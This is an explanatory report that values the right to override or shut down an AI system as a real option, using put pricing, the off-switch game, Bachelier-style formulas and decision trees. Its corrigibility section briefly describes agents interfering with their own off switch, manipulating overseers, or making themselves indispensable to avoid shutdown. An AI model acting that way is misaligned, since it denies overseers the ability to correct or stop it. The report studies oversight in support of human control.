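# Valuing the power to override or shut down an AI system as a real option

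## What does it mean to call an off switch an option?

Real options analysis is a method for valuing the freedom to change course later. It grew out of the pricing of financial options, and economists have applied it to oil fields, factories, research programmes and building land, where someone has to commit money before knowing the outcome. The power to overrule an AI system or switch it off is much like these cases. Whoever deploys the system pays now for monitoring, trained staff and another way of doing the work, and gets a right to intervene that they may never use. If that right is an option, the mathematics of options should help determine how much it is worth.

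### Calls, puts and real assets

A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a price fixed in advance, called the exercise price or strike. A put option is the right to sell at such a price. The buyer pays a premium for the contract and may let it lapse. A European option can be exercised on one date only, and an American option at any time until it expires. Since nobody has to exercise an option, its value can never be negative. As Krainer explains in *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics* (1998), this is also why options on riskier shares are worth more, because the holder keeps the gains and can avoid the losses by not exercising.

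Krainer gives a worked example of pricing a put. A share trades at $20 and will be worth either $25 or $15 one period from now. The put gives the right to sell the share at $18, and the risk-free interest rate is 5%. Suppose an investor buys three shares and ten puts. If the share rises, the puts are worthless and the shares are worth $75. If it falls, the shares are worth $45 and the puts pay $3 each, which again makes $75. A package that is certain to pay $75 must cost $71.43 today. The three shares account for $60 of that, so the ten puts cost $11.43, or $1.14 each. The calculation doesn't need the probability that the share will rise, because an investor can cancel the risk by holding the share and the put together.

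Black, Scholes and Merton published the general theory behind this in 1973. Stewart Myers, an economist at MIT, then applied it to assets other than securities. In *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, Myers (1976) observed that part of a firm's worth lies in investments it has not yet made and may decline to make. Each such opportunity is a call option on a real asset, with the future outlay as its strike price. The published version (Myers, 1977) uses the term "real options" for these opportunities. Myers also recognized that exercising a real option is less automatic than exercising an option on shares. A firm with risky debt will pass up some good investments because too much of the gain would go to its lenders, so the value of a real option depends partly on who holds it.

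A little later, works including Kensinger's *Project Abandonment as a Put Option* (1980) treated the right to abandon a project in a similar way. McDonald and Siegel's working paper *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) begins with a government considering a canal through Everglades National Park. Building would damage the park permanently, while waiting keeps every choice open, so the government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. In the version published in 1986, it is best, for reasonable parameter values, to wait until benefits are twice the costs. The same formula also prices the right to scrap a project, if the project is treated as the thing given up and its scrap value as the thing received. With a fixed scrap value, it is Merton's earlier formula for a put with no expiry date on a share. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) built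 this work into a general theory of investment.

Several familiar types of real option matter for AI. A firm may defer, waiting to deploy a system until it knows more. It may stage its commitment, as in Tewari's *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI in which a firm pays a limited cost to learn from a pilot and then decides on full deployment. It may abandon a system for good. Or it may move back and forth between two ways of operating, which economists call a switching option. People have this kind of option when they can turn a system off today and on again next week.

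*Valuing Oil Properties* compares option pricing with decision analysis, an older method from the 1960s that gives similar answers. The analyst draws a tree of events and choices and works back from the ends of its branches, taking expected values or utilities. Decision analysis is probably safer for an AI switch. Nobody can buy shares in the value of letting an AI system run, so the analyst can't avoid using probabilities, as was possible in Krainer's example, and someone has to supply them. Using a formula without checking that its conditions hold is a known problem in the field. Borison (2003), in *Real Options Analysis*, complained that the competing methods rest on assumptions that often go unstated and sometimes contradict one another.

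### The right to shut down as a put

In this report, the overseer is the person or body with the authority and the means to intervene. The fallback is whatever does the work when the system is off, which may be the staff who did it before, an older program, or nothing at all. A switch is any working capacity to intervene, including the people, tools and authority it needs.

Write *V* for the value of letting the system run, as the overseer sees it at the moment of decision, and *F* for the value of the fallback. Someone who has deployed the system without a switch gets *V*, good or bad. Someone with a perfect switch gets whichever is larger, and

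max(*V*, *F*) = *V* + max(*F* − *V*, 0).

The last term is the payoff of a put on the running system with strike *F*. It is zero when the system does better than the fallback, and otherwise it equals the shortfall. Suppose an insurer's claims system turns out to be worth 30 a month and the old claims desk 50. Shutting the system down then gains the insurer 20 a month. If the system is instead worth 80, the insurer leaves it on and the put pays nothing.

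The same quantity also equals *F* + max(*V* − *F*, 0), which is the payoff to someone who starts with the fallback and holds a call option on the system. Under this formula, a firm that waits and a firm that deploys with a perfect switch have the same payoff. Their payoffs differ if the deployed system earns something while the other firm waits, or does damage that a shutdown can't repair.

| Option term | Put on a share | Switch on an AI system |
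|---|---|---|
| Underlying | The share | The value of letting the system run |
| Strike | The price at which the holder may sell | The value of the fallback |
| Premium | The price of the contract | The cost of building the switch and keeping it in working order |
| Exercise | Selling the share | Actually intervening |
| Expiry | A date in the contract | The moment when withdrawal stops being practicable |

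The strike price is one of the looser parts of the analogy. In a textbook case, it is a number fixed by contract. In NYU Stern's *Valuing an Option to Abandon*, for example, Disney holds a share in a property venture worth $254 million, with the right to sell it back to the developer for $150 million at any time in the next five years. An AI system has no such guaranteed exit price. Its fallback is a claims desk whose staff may have left, so the strike can change along with the value of the underlying asset. Berger, Ofek and Swary (1996), in *Investor Valuation of the Abandonment Option*, worked with this kind of put, in which both the value of continuing and the exit value are uncertain. On that theory, assets that others could easily use make the right to exit more valuable. The analogue for AI would be a fallback that stays useful whether or not it has to take over from the system.

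The premium is also unusual, because an investor pays once, while an overseer pays a carrying cost in every period for which the switch has to work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight can also reduce an agent's ability to operate autonomously, which is what makes an agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) worth deploying. In option terms, a clumsy switch lowers the value of the underlying asset as well as costing money.

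An off switch has no written expiry date. It expires as an option at lock-in, when a deployment can no longer be withdrawn at acceptable cost, and an organisation may reach that state gradually while still holding every formal right to leave. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, describes a state that keeps full legal jurisdiction over a service but cannot leave its cloud provider without rewriting applications, moving large datasets and retraining staff. Tran calls the practical alternatives that remain after a technological commitment "retained option value". One way to handle the missing date comes from McDonald and Siegel, who let an investment opportunity become worthless at a random time. A higher chance of that happening has the same effect as a higher interest rate. A switch that might stop being usable in any given month could be discounted in the same way.

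The payoff must be corrected for sunk harm, the share of a harm that is already done and beyond repair when the switch takes effect. If an agent has erased the only copy of a company's files, shutting it down saves very little. The probabilities used in the calculation may also be in doubt. Doubt about which probability distribution is right is called model uncertainty, or ambiguity, and it differs from risk, where a single trusted distribution describes the uncertainty. Some decision rules for ambiguity do not rely on a single set of odds.

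### Override, shutdown and corrigibility

An override replaces or blocks a single action or decision by the system. A shutdown stops the whole system and switches to the fallback. Policy documents often treat the two together, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its top marks only to policies that specify working mechanisms for both. An overseer without a way to override selected actions may have to shut down the whole system. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. As Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026), the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July.

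A set of options on separate actions is always worth at least as much as a single option on all of them, before subtracting the cost of holding the options. Suppose one action is worth 40 more than blocking it and another is worth 30 less. An overseer who can override each action separately allows the first and blocks the second, for a gain of 40. An overseer who can only stop both or neither allows both, for a gain of 10.

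Approval before each action is a bundle of this sort. Each request carries a small put option that expires when the action goes ahead. The premium is the overseer's attention, which the request uses up whether or not the overseer approves. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models such a process: at each step the system either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees. It extends *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a one-shot model of a robot that is unsure what its human wants and may let the human turn it off. Under the strictest protocol in *The Oversight Game*, the human's only way to oversee is to shut the system down permanently. Exercising one option then eliminates all the later ones, so the overseer should presumably be slower to refuse than under a protocol that allows rejecting a single action.

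Corrigibility is a property of the AI system, not of the overseer. A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge of it. Soares et al. (2015), quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), define it as a system that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". They also asked that it repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and that any new systems it creates be corrigible too. It is hard to make a capable agent corrigible. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proved that an agent that meets a few innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with its own off switch, either by stopping people from using it or by getting them to use it, even if this means giving up something the agent values.

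Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, split a version of corrigibility into three properties that translate fairly well into option terms. Obedience means that the system shuts down on request, so the human can actually exercise the option. Vigilance means that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing has a lower expected value than stopping, so the human always exercises the put when it is worth exercising. Caution means that shutting down does no net harm in expectation, which sets a minimum for the strike, the value the human receives on shutdown. Without caution, a system could stay on by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that a system with all three properties leaves the human no worse off, in expectation, than a neutral baseline. This guarantees safety but implies little about value, because a human who always requests shutdown counts as vigilant yet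 gets nothing from the system beyond what the fallback would have given.

### Three conditions

Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017), in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, define an option as a right, without an obligation, to take a specified future action at a specified cost. This definition can easily be stretched to cover any decision that somebody might revisit. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, objected to this, arguing that a series of investments is not in itself a real option. An AI off switch is an option only if three conditions hold.

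An off switch is an option only if the right to use it is credible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what an overseer needs beyond a button: permission, skill, willingness to take the risk, a correct picture of the situation, and an intervention that addresses the problem. Perez, a law professor, similarly argues that stopping is an institutional practice, and had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. Because a list of harms leaves out the cases in which somebody intervened in time, the 80% is not a failure rate for switches, but it does suggest that many deployments never had a switch that an overseer could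 use.

An off switch has value as an option only if the overseer can learn something useful before the last moment to withdraw the system. If they learn nothing after deployment, they face the same choice at that moment as they did at the start, and the right to make it again is worth nothing. The option's value therefore depends on how much of the uncertainty is resolved in time. An overseer may be extremely uncertain about a system and still have no valuable option to shut it down, if its faults come to light only through the disaster they cause.

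The overseer also has to be free not to act. A rule that shuts the system down at every alarm may be good policy, but it is a commitment rather than an option, and it can lose money by stopping a system that was doing better than the fallback. An overseer who is free not to act may also fail to act when they should. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that an organisation with the capacity for oversight may still forgo it because of cost or negligence. Adner and Levinthal's objection also applies here. They argue that the more a firm's choices evolve through its own exploration, the less structured its decision to abandon becomes. A company that keeps finding new uses for a disappointing system may never reach a point at which its plan requires it to stop.

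Tewari reads Adner and Levinthal as requiring, among other things, that a real option have a bounded downside. A share option meets this requirement because the buyer can lose only the premium, but an off switch meets it only to the extent that harm can still be prevented or reversed when somebody uses it.

### A thin literature

Very little work prices the right to shut down an AI system directly. Most related work concerns the decision to deploy. Tewari compares deploying, piloting and waiting, but a firm that deploys in that model cannot withdraw afterwards, so the model has no put option. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies real options to a race for artificial general intelligence and finds a "suicide region", in which a developer deploys at an expected loss to keep a rival from winning. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, applies Dixit and Pindyck's reasoning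 and the related idea of quasi-option value from environmental economics to irreversible actions by AI systems, but does not calculate a price. Research on corrigibility examines whether a system will let people stop it, but mostly leaves aside what keeping that power costs and how much of the cost is worth bearing.

Valuing an off switch requires combining work from separate fields. Real options theory supplies the payoff and the rules for exercising the option. The economics of risky technology deals with how fast people learn about a hazard and who pays when it causes harm. The theory of corrigibility addresses the possibility that the underlying asset, here the AI system, may interfere with the contract, a problem that the buyer of a share option never faces.

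## How is the value of an off switch calculated?

The simplest calculation involves one action, one decision and an overseer who makes no mistakes. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell built a model of this kind in *The Off-Switch Game* to find out when a robot would have reason to leave its own off switch working. With a small change of interpretation, their formula also gives the value of the switch.

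### The off-switch game

In the game, a robot can take one action, which is worth *U* to a human. *U* may be positive or negative, and the robot doesn't know which; it has only a probability distribution over the possible values. The robot moves first, and can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human. The human's payoffs are as follows.

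| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the human | 0 | *U* |
| Acts at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human in this model knows *U*, and allows the action if *U* is zero or more. Waiting is then worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E stands for the expected value, an average weighted by probability. If the robot doesn't wait, the best it can achieve is the better of acting and switching itself off, which is max(E[*U*], 0). The robot's incentive to wait is the difference:

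Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

Theorem 1 of the paper states that Δ is never negative when the human is rational, and is strictly positive if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Waiting improves on acting at once by removing only the bad outcomes, and on switching off by adding only the good ones. Δ is the smaller of these two gains. The result holds even if the robot is almost sure that the action is good.

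The theorem assumes that the human chooses well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot should do when the human may not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that the theorem can also fail when the robot and the human each have information that the other lacks.

The human's choice also has to depend on *U*. If the human presses the switch at random, waiting is worth a weighted average of E[*U*] and zero, which can't exceed the larger of the two. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors compare such a switch to a lightning strike. An overseer who shuts systems down for reasons unrelated to how well they work gets no option value from the power to do so.

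The paper compares Δ to the value of information and doesn't mention options, but Δ can be read as an option price after one substitution. Let *U* = *V* − *F*, where *V* is the value of letting the system run and *F* is the value of the fallback, so that the fallback counts as zero. Then Δ, here called the switch value, is the expected value with a perfect switch minus the best expected value available without one.

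If the system looks better than the fallback on average, people would deploy it even without an off switch. The switch's value is then the expected payoff of a put, E[max(−*U*, 0)], where *U* is the system's payoff minus the fallback's. If the system looks worse on average, people would try it only if they had a switch, and would otherwise stay with the fallback. The switch's value is then the expected payoff of a call, E[max(*U*, 0)].

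In the game, the human knows *U* and the robot doesn't, whereas under this interpretation the overseer of a real deployment doesn't know *U* when paying for the switch and learns it later. The arithmetic is the same because in both cases someone who doesn't yet know *U* has to value a choice that will be made by someone who does. Δ is an upper bound on what a real switch can be worth, because the calculation assumes that the overseer learns everything about *U* before having to decide and that the system does no lasting damage in the meantime.

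### Booking a hotel

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the value is zero. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, and Alice's power to refuse is worth 18 − 10 = 8.

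Valuing the refusal as a put option gives the same answer. The booking has a 40% chance of being a mistake, and a mistake loses 20 on average, so the right to block it is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8.

Neth then makes Rob more confident, with values between −10 and 90. The range is as wide as before, but booking outright is now worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the power to refuse is worth only 0.5. That is a sixteenth of what it was, because a mistake is a quarter as likely and, on average, a quarter as bad.

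### When the value is normally distributed

A uniform distribution rules out any value beyond its two ends, which is seldom realistic. Suppose instead that *U* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and that *m* is positive, so the switch is a put.

Write *U* as *m* + *sZ*, where *Z* is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system does worse than the fallback when *Z* is below −*m*/*s*. In those cases the put pays −*m* − *sZ*, and in all others it pays nothing. Its expected payoff therefore has two parts:

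- The −*m* part contributes −*m* · Φ(−*m*/*s*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that *Z* is below *x*.
- The −*sZ* part contributes *s* · φ(*m*/*s*), where φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*. This follows because the integral of *z*φ(*z*) from minus infinity up to *a* is −φ(*a*), and the curve has the same height at −*m*/*s* as at *m*/*s*.

If *m* is negative, the switch is a call, and the symmetry of the bell curve gives the same result with *m* replaced by its absolute value. One formula covers both cases:

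switch value = *s* · φ(*m*/*s*) − |*m*| · Φ(−|*m*|/*s*).

If a system's value relative to the fallback has mean 10 and standard deviation 20, then *m*/*s* is 0.5, φ(0.5) is 0.3521 and Φ(−0.5) is 0.3085. The switch value is 20 × 0.3521 − 10 × 0.3085, or 3.96. An overseer would use this switch about 31% of the time and avoid an average loss of 12.8 each time. The table keeps the standard deviation at 20 and varies the mean.

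| Mean value relative to the fallback | Chance that the system is worse than the fallback | Best expected value without a switch | Expected value with a switch | Switch value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 69% | 0 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 7.98 | 7.98 |
| 10 | 31% | 10 | 13.96 | 3.96 |
| 20 | 16% | 20 | 21.67 | 1.67 |
| 30 | 7% | 30 | 30.59 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.6% | 50 | 50.04 | 0.04 |

The switch is worth most when the system and the fallback look equally good, because the overseer is then least sure which to choose. At a mean of 30, it is worth only 0.59. This is a problem for safety, because little seems to be lost by dropping the switch on systems that people expect to do well, and organisations will probably use those systems most widely.

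That result depends partly on the thin tails of the normal distribution, which make very bad outcomes extremely rare. Suppose the system is worth 32 with probability 99% and −169 with probability 1%. Its mean is still about 30 and its standard deviation still about 20, but the switch is worth 0.01 × 169 = 1.69, almost three times as much. The formula can therefore understate the switch's value for a system that might occasionally do great harm, so the tail needs a separate check.

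Researchers in finance and decision analysis each derived this formula long before anyone applied it to AI. In finance, it comes from Louis Bachelier's 1900 doctoral thesis. *A Black–Scholes user's guide to the Bachelier model* (Choi, Kwak and colleagues, 2021) gives the price of a put on a normally distributed asset, which becomes the formula above when the strike is zero. The better-known Black–Scholes model assumes that prices can't fall below zero. When oil futures prices did fall below zero in April 2020, two large exchanges temporarily switched their oil options to Bachelier's model. An AI system can easily be worth less than its fallback, so the difference in their values can be negative and Bachelier's model is more suitable here too.

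Decision analysts call the same expression the unit normal loss integral, and trace it to Raiffa and Schlaifer. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, extend it to choices among three alternatives. An overseer has three alternatives if the system can run fully, run in a restricted mode, or be shut off. Lee and colleagues tested their version on a clinical trial of three inhaler treatments. At one common valuation of health, it put the value of removing all uncertainty at $1,019 per patient, while a simulation that didn't assume normality gave $976. They also warn that the formula can mislead when the assumption of normality fails.

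The formula for the switch value also follows from Theorem 2 of *The Off-Switch Game*, which gives the robot's incentive when *U* is normally distributed and the human may make mistakes. The incentive is the variance *s*² times a measure of how sharply the human's decision responds to *U*, minus |*m*| times the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A rational human switches from refusing to allowing exactly at *U* = 0, so the measure of responsiveness becomes the height of the distribution of *U* at zero, φ(*m*/*s*)/*s*.

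### More than one period

So far the overseer has decided only once, but someone supervising a running system can decide again next month, with more information. *The Oversight Game* allows for this, and reduces to the off-switch game if the human always oversees, can only permit or shut down, and decides only once. A small tree is enough to value the repeated right to stop.

Suppose letting a system run is worth 100 today. In each of two periods, this value rises or falls by half, with equal probability. The fallback is always worth 90, and there is no discounting. After one period the system is worth 150 or 50. After two it is worth 225, 75 or 25, and it can reach 75 by rising then falling or by falling then rising.

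The overseer can value the right to abandon the system by working backward from the final step. There, the right is worth nothing if the system's value is 225, 15 if it is 75, and 65 if it is 25. One step earlier, at 150, the next move leads to 225 or 75, so the right is worth the average of 0 and 15, which is 7.5. At 50, the overseer can shut down at once and gain 40, or wait and gain the average of 15 and 65, which is also 40. Today the right is therefore worth the average of 7.5 and 40, or 23.75. Without the right, the best choice is to deploy, for an expected value of 100, and having the right raises the value of deployment to 123.75.

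If the overseer could act only after the first period, the right would be worth half of 40, or 20. The other 3.75 comes from being able to stop a system that does well at first and badly later. At 50, waiting and shutting down are worth the same because the system can no longer get back above 90. If waiting caused any loss, it would be better to shut down at once.

*Using Binomial Decision Trees to Solve Real-Option Valuation Problems* (Brandão, Dyer and Hahn, 2005) solves an industrial case in much the same way. A firm can spend $60 million now on permits, $400 million in a year on design and $800 million later on construction, for a plant that would be worth $1 billion today. Committing to all the spending at the start would lose money. With the right to stop at each stage, the opportunity is worth $71 million, or $11 million after paying for the permits. If the plant's value falls in the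 first year, the best plan is to abandon the project.

Brandão and his co-authors adjust the probabilities in their tree to reflect how markets price risk. The AI example uses ordinary probabilities because there are no market prices to draw on. For such cases, Smith (1999), in *Much Ado About Options?*, recommends discounting plain expected values at the risk-free rate.

A common mistake is to choose a discount rate for the project without the option and keep that rate after adding the option. Brandão and colleagues point out that the right to stop changes the project's risk, so the old rate may no longer be appropriate.

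As a tree like this is divided into more and shorter periods, its result approaches that of the standard option formulas. NYU Stern uses one of these formulas to value Disney's right to sell its share of the property venture at $7.86 million. That is more than the project's expected profit without the right, a net present value of $4 million.

### Keeping or dropping the switch

These figures exclude the cost of maintaining the switch. The basic rule is to keep it for another period if its value over that period exceeds its carrying cost. Suppose the carrying cost is 2 per period and the standard deviation is 20. With a mean of 10, the switch is worth 3.96 and should be kept. If the mean rises to 30, its value falls to 0.59 and the rule is to drop it.

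Whether an off switch is worth paying for can change as the overseer learns more about the system's value. In the earlier tree, suppose the overseer must pay 10 at the start of each period for the right to act at the end of it. In the first period that right is worth 20, so the overseer should pay. If the system's value falls to 50, the overseer shuts it down. If it rises to 150, the right to act at the end of the second period is worth only 7.5, so the overseer should stop paying and give up the switch. There is then a 50% chance that the value falls to 75 and the overseer is stuck with the system, losing 15 compared with the fallback, but this expected loss of 7.5 is less than the 10 saved.

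The calculation assumes the overseer could rebuild the switch later for the same cost. If the fallback's staff have left for good, dropping the switch now also gives up its value in every later period. The comparison should include that loss, which makes keeping the switch more attractive.

The rule compares the value of information with its cost. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the expected value of perfect information as the expected benefit of deciding with all uncertainty resolved, minus the highest expected benefit achievable with current knowledge. When the status quo is valued at zero, this is the formula for Δ. A switch has value only if somebody might use it, because information that cannot change the decision has no value.

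Neth sets out a theorem, published by I. J. Good in 1967, that explains why the value of an off switch can't be negative before costs. Under certain assumptions, someone who can learn for free before choosing should never expect to do worse by learning first, because they can still make the choice they would have made anyway. Real monitoring isn't free, so the value after costs can be negative.

Neth objects that deferring differs from learning for the robot, because a robot that defers has to accept the human's answer, while one that only learns the answer could still ignore it. This objection doesn't apply to an overseer, who learns about the system and then makes the choice. But without a switch, even good monitoring gives no more than max(E[*U*], 0), so the carrying cost has to include both the monitoring and the power to act on it.

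Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives a numerical example. A warehouse robot can detect a damaged shelf bracket that its supervisor can't see. The chance of damage is 30%. If the bracket is damaged, picking up the item means a loss of 840 for a supervisor who cares about safety, and the robot puts the chance of having such a supervisor at one half. Asking carries a penalty of 100. If the robot asks only when it has found damage, and a supervisor who cares about safety then stops it, the expected gain is 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

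The gain depends on the supervisor treating the request as a warning. Based on the supervisor's own information, the pick is worth 49 on average, so a supervisor who ignored the warning would let the pick go ahead. If the robot asked about every pick, its requests would carry no information, and each would still cost 100.

Tong treats the cost of asking as fixed, but in practice it depends on what else the supervisor has to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that share one human and finds that each answer delays every other task waiting for that person. Adding a task can also reverse which of two others the human should answer first. An organisation that puts more agents under the same supervisor therefore raises the carrying cost of the switches it already has, and some may no longer be worth keeping.

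## Does more uncertainty always make the switch worth more?

Options on volatile shares cost more than options on steady ones, and people often infer that real options are also worth more when uncertainty is greater. For AI, this would mean that the less an overseer knows about a system, the more the power to stop it is worth. The formula for normally distributed values seems to support this. If a system's value relative to the fallback has a mean of 10, the switch is worth 0.83 at a standard deviation of 10, 3.96 at 20 and 11.45 at 40. These figures and the calculations below are illustrations with invented inputs, not estimates for any real system.

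The derivative of the formula with respect to *s* is φ(*m*/*s*), because the other terms cancel. At a standard deviation of 20, increasing it by one unit therefore adds about 0.35 to the switch value, and the gain per unit can never exceed 0.40. In *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot likewise has a stronger incentive to let the human decide when it is less sure that its action is what the human wants.

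The result is correct, but it depends on conditions that AI systems often fail to meet.

### Why a wider spread can help

Suppose one possible outcome is that the system is worth 5. Now suppose that outcome splits into two equally likely ones, −15 and 25, which still average 5. An overseer with a switch used to get 5. Now the overseer shuts the system down if it is worth −15, getting zero, and keeps it running if it is worth 25. The average payoff rises by 7.5, to 12.5, because the switch prevents the loss without reducing the gain.

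Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) defined this kind of change precisely in *Increasing Risk*. A mean-preserving spread moves probability from the middle of a distribution to its tails without changing the average. They proved that a series of such spreads is equivalent to adding noise that averages zero whatever the starting value, and also to making a gamble less attractive to every risk-averse person.

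The noise version gives a short proof. Let *U* be the system's value relative to the fallback, and let *U* + *Z* be the riskier version, where *Z* averages zero for every value of *U*. With a switch, the overseer gets max(*U*, 0). This function is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. So for any fixed value *u*,

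E[max(*u* + *Z*, 0)] ≥ max(*u*, 0).

Averaging over all values of *U* gives

E[max(*U* + *Z*, 0)] ≥ E[max(*U*, 0)].

The mean hasn't changed, so the best expected value without a switch, max(E[*U*], 0), hasn't changed either. The switch value is the expected value with a switch minus this amount, and it can't fall.

More uncertainty can leave the switch's value unchanged. If an outcome of 40 splits into 20 and 60, the overseer leaves the system on either way, so the switch gains no value. Rasmusen (2007), in *When Does Extra Risk Strictly Increase an Option's Value?*, complains that even experts and textbooks blur the distinction between saying that extra risk never lowers an option's value and saying that it always raises it.

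The proof also counts every unit of loss equally. Jagannathan (1984), in *Call Options and the Risk of Underlying Securities*, showed by example that the market price of a call need not rise with the riskiness of the share. As Rasmusen explains, the riskier option might pay most when investors are already rich and value the money less. By contrast, if an AI system tends to fail when its owner is already in trouble, the off switch is worth more than its average payoff.

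### Uncertainty that nobody resolves

So far we have assumed that the overseer learns the system's exact value before deciding. In practice, monitoring gives them a better estimate, and they shut the system down if that estimate is below zero. The switch's value then depends on the spread of the estimates they might reach, which is smaller than the spread of the system's true value. The variance of the true value (the square of its standard deviation) equals the variance of the updated estimate plus the average variance remaining after the update.

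With a standard deviation of 20, the total variance is 400. If monitoring resolves a quarter of it, the updated estimate has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so the switch value drops from 3.96 to 0.83.

| Share of variance resolved in time | Standard deviation of the updated estimate | Switch value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 3.96 |
| 75% | 17.3 | 3.03 |
| 50% | 14.1 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 10 | 0.83 |
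| 10% | 6.3 | 0.15 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

If uncertainty about the system rises to a standard deviation of 40 but monitoring still resolves a variance of only 100, the value of the switch stays at 0.83. This is because the overseer can't act on any of the added uncertainty.

Extra uncertainty can even lower the value of flexibility if it makes what people learn less informative. *Value of Flexibility in Managing R&D Projects Revisited* (Santiago and Vakili, 2004) studies a development project that managers may continue, improve or abandon at each stage. The managers can see how development is going, but not what performance the market will require. In one example, as the standard deviation of that requirement rises from almost nothing to 3 and then to 4, the value of flexibility rises from zero to 13.04 and then falls to 12.68. Past some point, more uncertainty about the requirement weakens the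 link between the progress managers can see and the money the product will earn.

Monitoring and the switch therefore depend on each other. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) proves that a change in someone's options makes information more valuable to them exactly when it makes their payoff more convex in their beliefs. Without a switch, the payoff from a running system is E[*U*], which is linear in beliefs. A switch adds a kink that makes it more convex.

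### Rare disasters

Rothschild and Stiglitz also showed that greater risk, in their sense, is not the same as greater variance. In an example from Rasmusen, one asset is worth 7 with probability 80% and 12 with probability 20%, and a second is worth 10 with probability 80% and nothing with probability 20%. Both have a mean of 8, and the second has four times the variance. But a call with a strike of 11 is worth 0.2 on the first asset (ignoring interest) and nothing on the second, which is never worth more than 10.

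The same thing happens with an off switch. The value of each system below has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 20, and the overseer learns that value in time to act.

| Possible values relative to the fallback | Switch value |
|---|---|
| 30 or −10, equally likely | 5.00 |
| Normal distribution | 3.96 |
| Usually 12.01, with a 1% chance of a drop of 201 | 1.89 |
| Usually 7.99, with a 1% chance of a jump of 201 | 0 |

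The mean and standard deviation of *U* limit the switch's value but don't determine it. The put's payoff, max(−*U*, 0), equals half of |*U*| − *U*. The average of |*U*| can't exceed the square root of the average of *U*², which is √(20² + 10²), or 22.36, when the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 20. The switch can therefore be worth anywhere from zero to (22.36 − 10)/2, or 6.18.

At a mean of 10, the switch is worth less with the rare disaster than with the normal distribution, but at a mean of 30 it is worth more. At the lower mean, a normally distributed system often turns out somewhat worse than the fallback, and most of the switch's value comes from avoiding these moderate losses. They become rare as the mean rises, while the disaster stays almost as bad. The switch is worth the same in both cases at a mean of about 19.

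The figure of 1.89 also holds only if the overseer sees the drop coming. If they don't, the system appears to be worth 10 on average until the loss happens, so they leave it on and the switch is worth nothing.

A partial warning falls between these two cases. Suppose an alarm catches half of the drops in time but goes off in 5% of the cases where nothing is wrong. Stopping at every alarm avoids an average loss of 0.94 and gives up an average gain of 0.59, so the switch is worth 0.35. If the false alarm rate rises above about 8%, the overseer is better off ignoring the alarm, and the switch is worth nothing again. For rare disasters, the quality of the warning probably matters more than the exact size of the spread.

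### News that changes the mean as well

The textbook result assumes that the mean stays fixed. This happens automatically in the standard model of share options. Santiago and Vakili show that raising the volatility in that model doesn't change the value of a project whose managers always carry on, and that the right to abandon the project is a European put. In other settings, the mean and the spread can change together. In another of their examples, a product's possible payoffs widen from between 50 and 250 to between 0 and 300, and the value of flexibility falls from 18.07 to 14.81. The product is likely to meet the market's requirement, so the wider range raises its expected payoff. The project's value without flexibility rises from −20.07 to −1.22, so the right to abandon it would prevent less loss.

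With AI systems, news that widens the spread is more often bad. If an agent deletes a customer's records, for example, its owner becomes less certain and less hopeful about the system. Suppose the standard deviation rises from 20 to 30.

| Situation | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected value without a switch | Expected value with a switch | Switch value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 10 | 20 | 10 | 13.96 | 3.96 |
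| Wider spread, same mean | 10 | 30 | 10 | 17.63 | 7.63 |
| Wider spread, somewhat lower mean | 0 | 30 | 0 | 11.97 | 11.97 |
| Wider spread, much lower mean | −30 | 30 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

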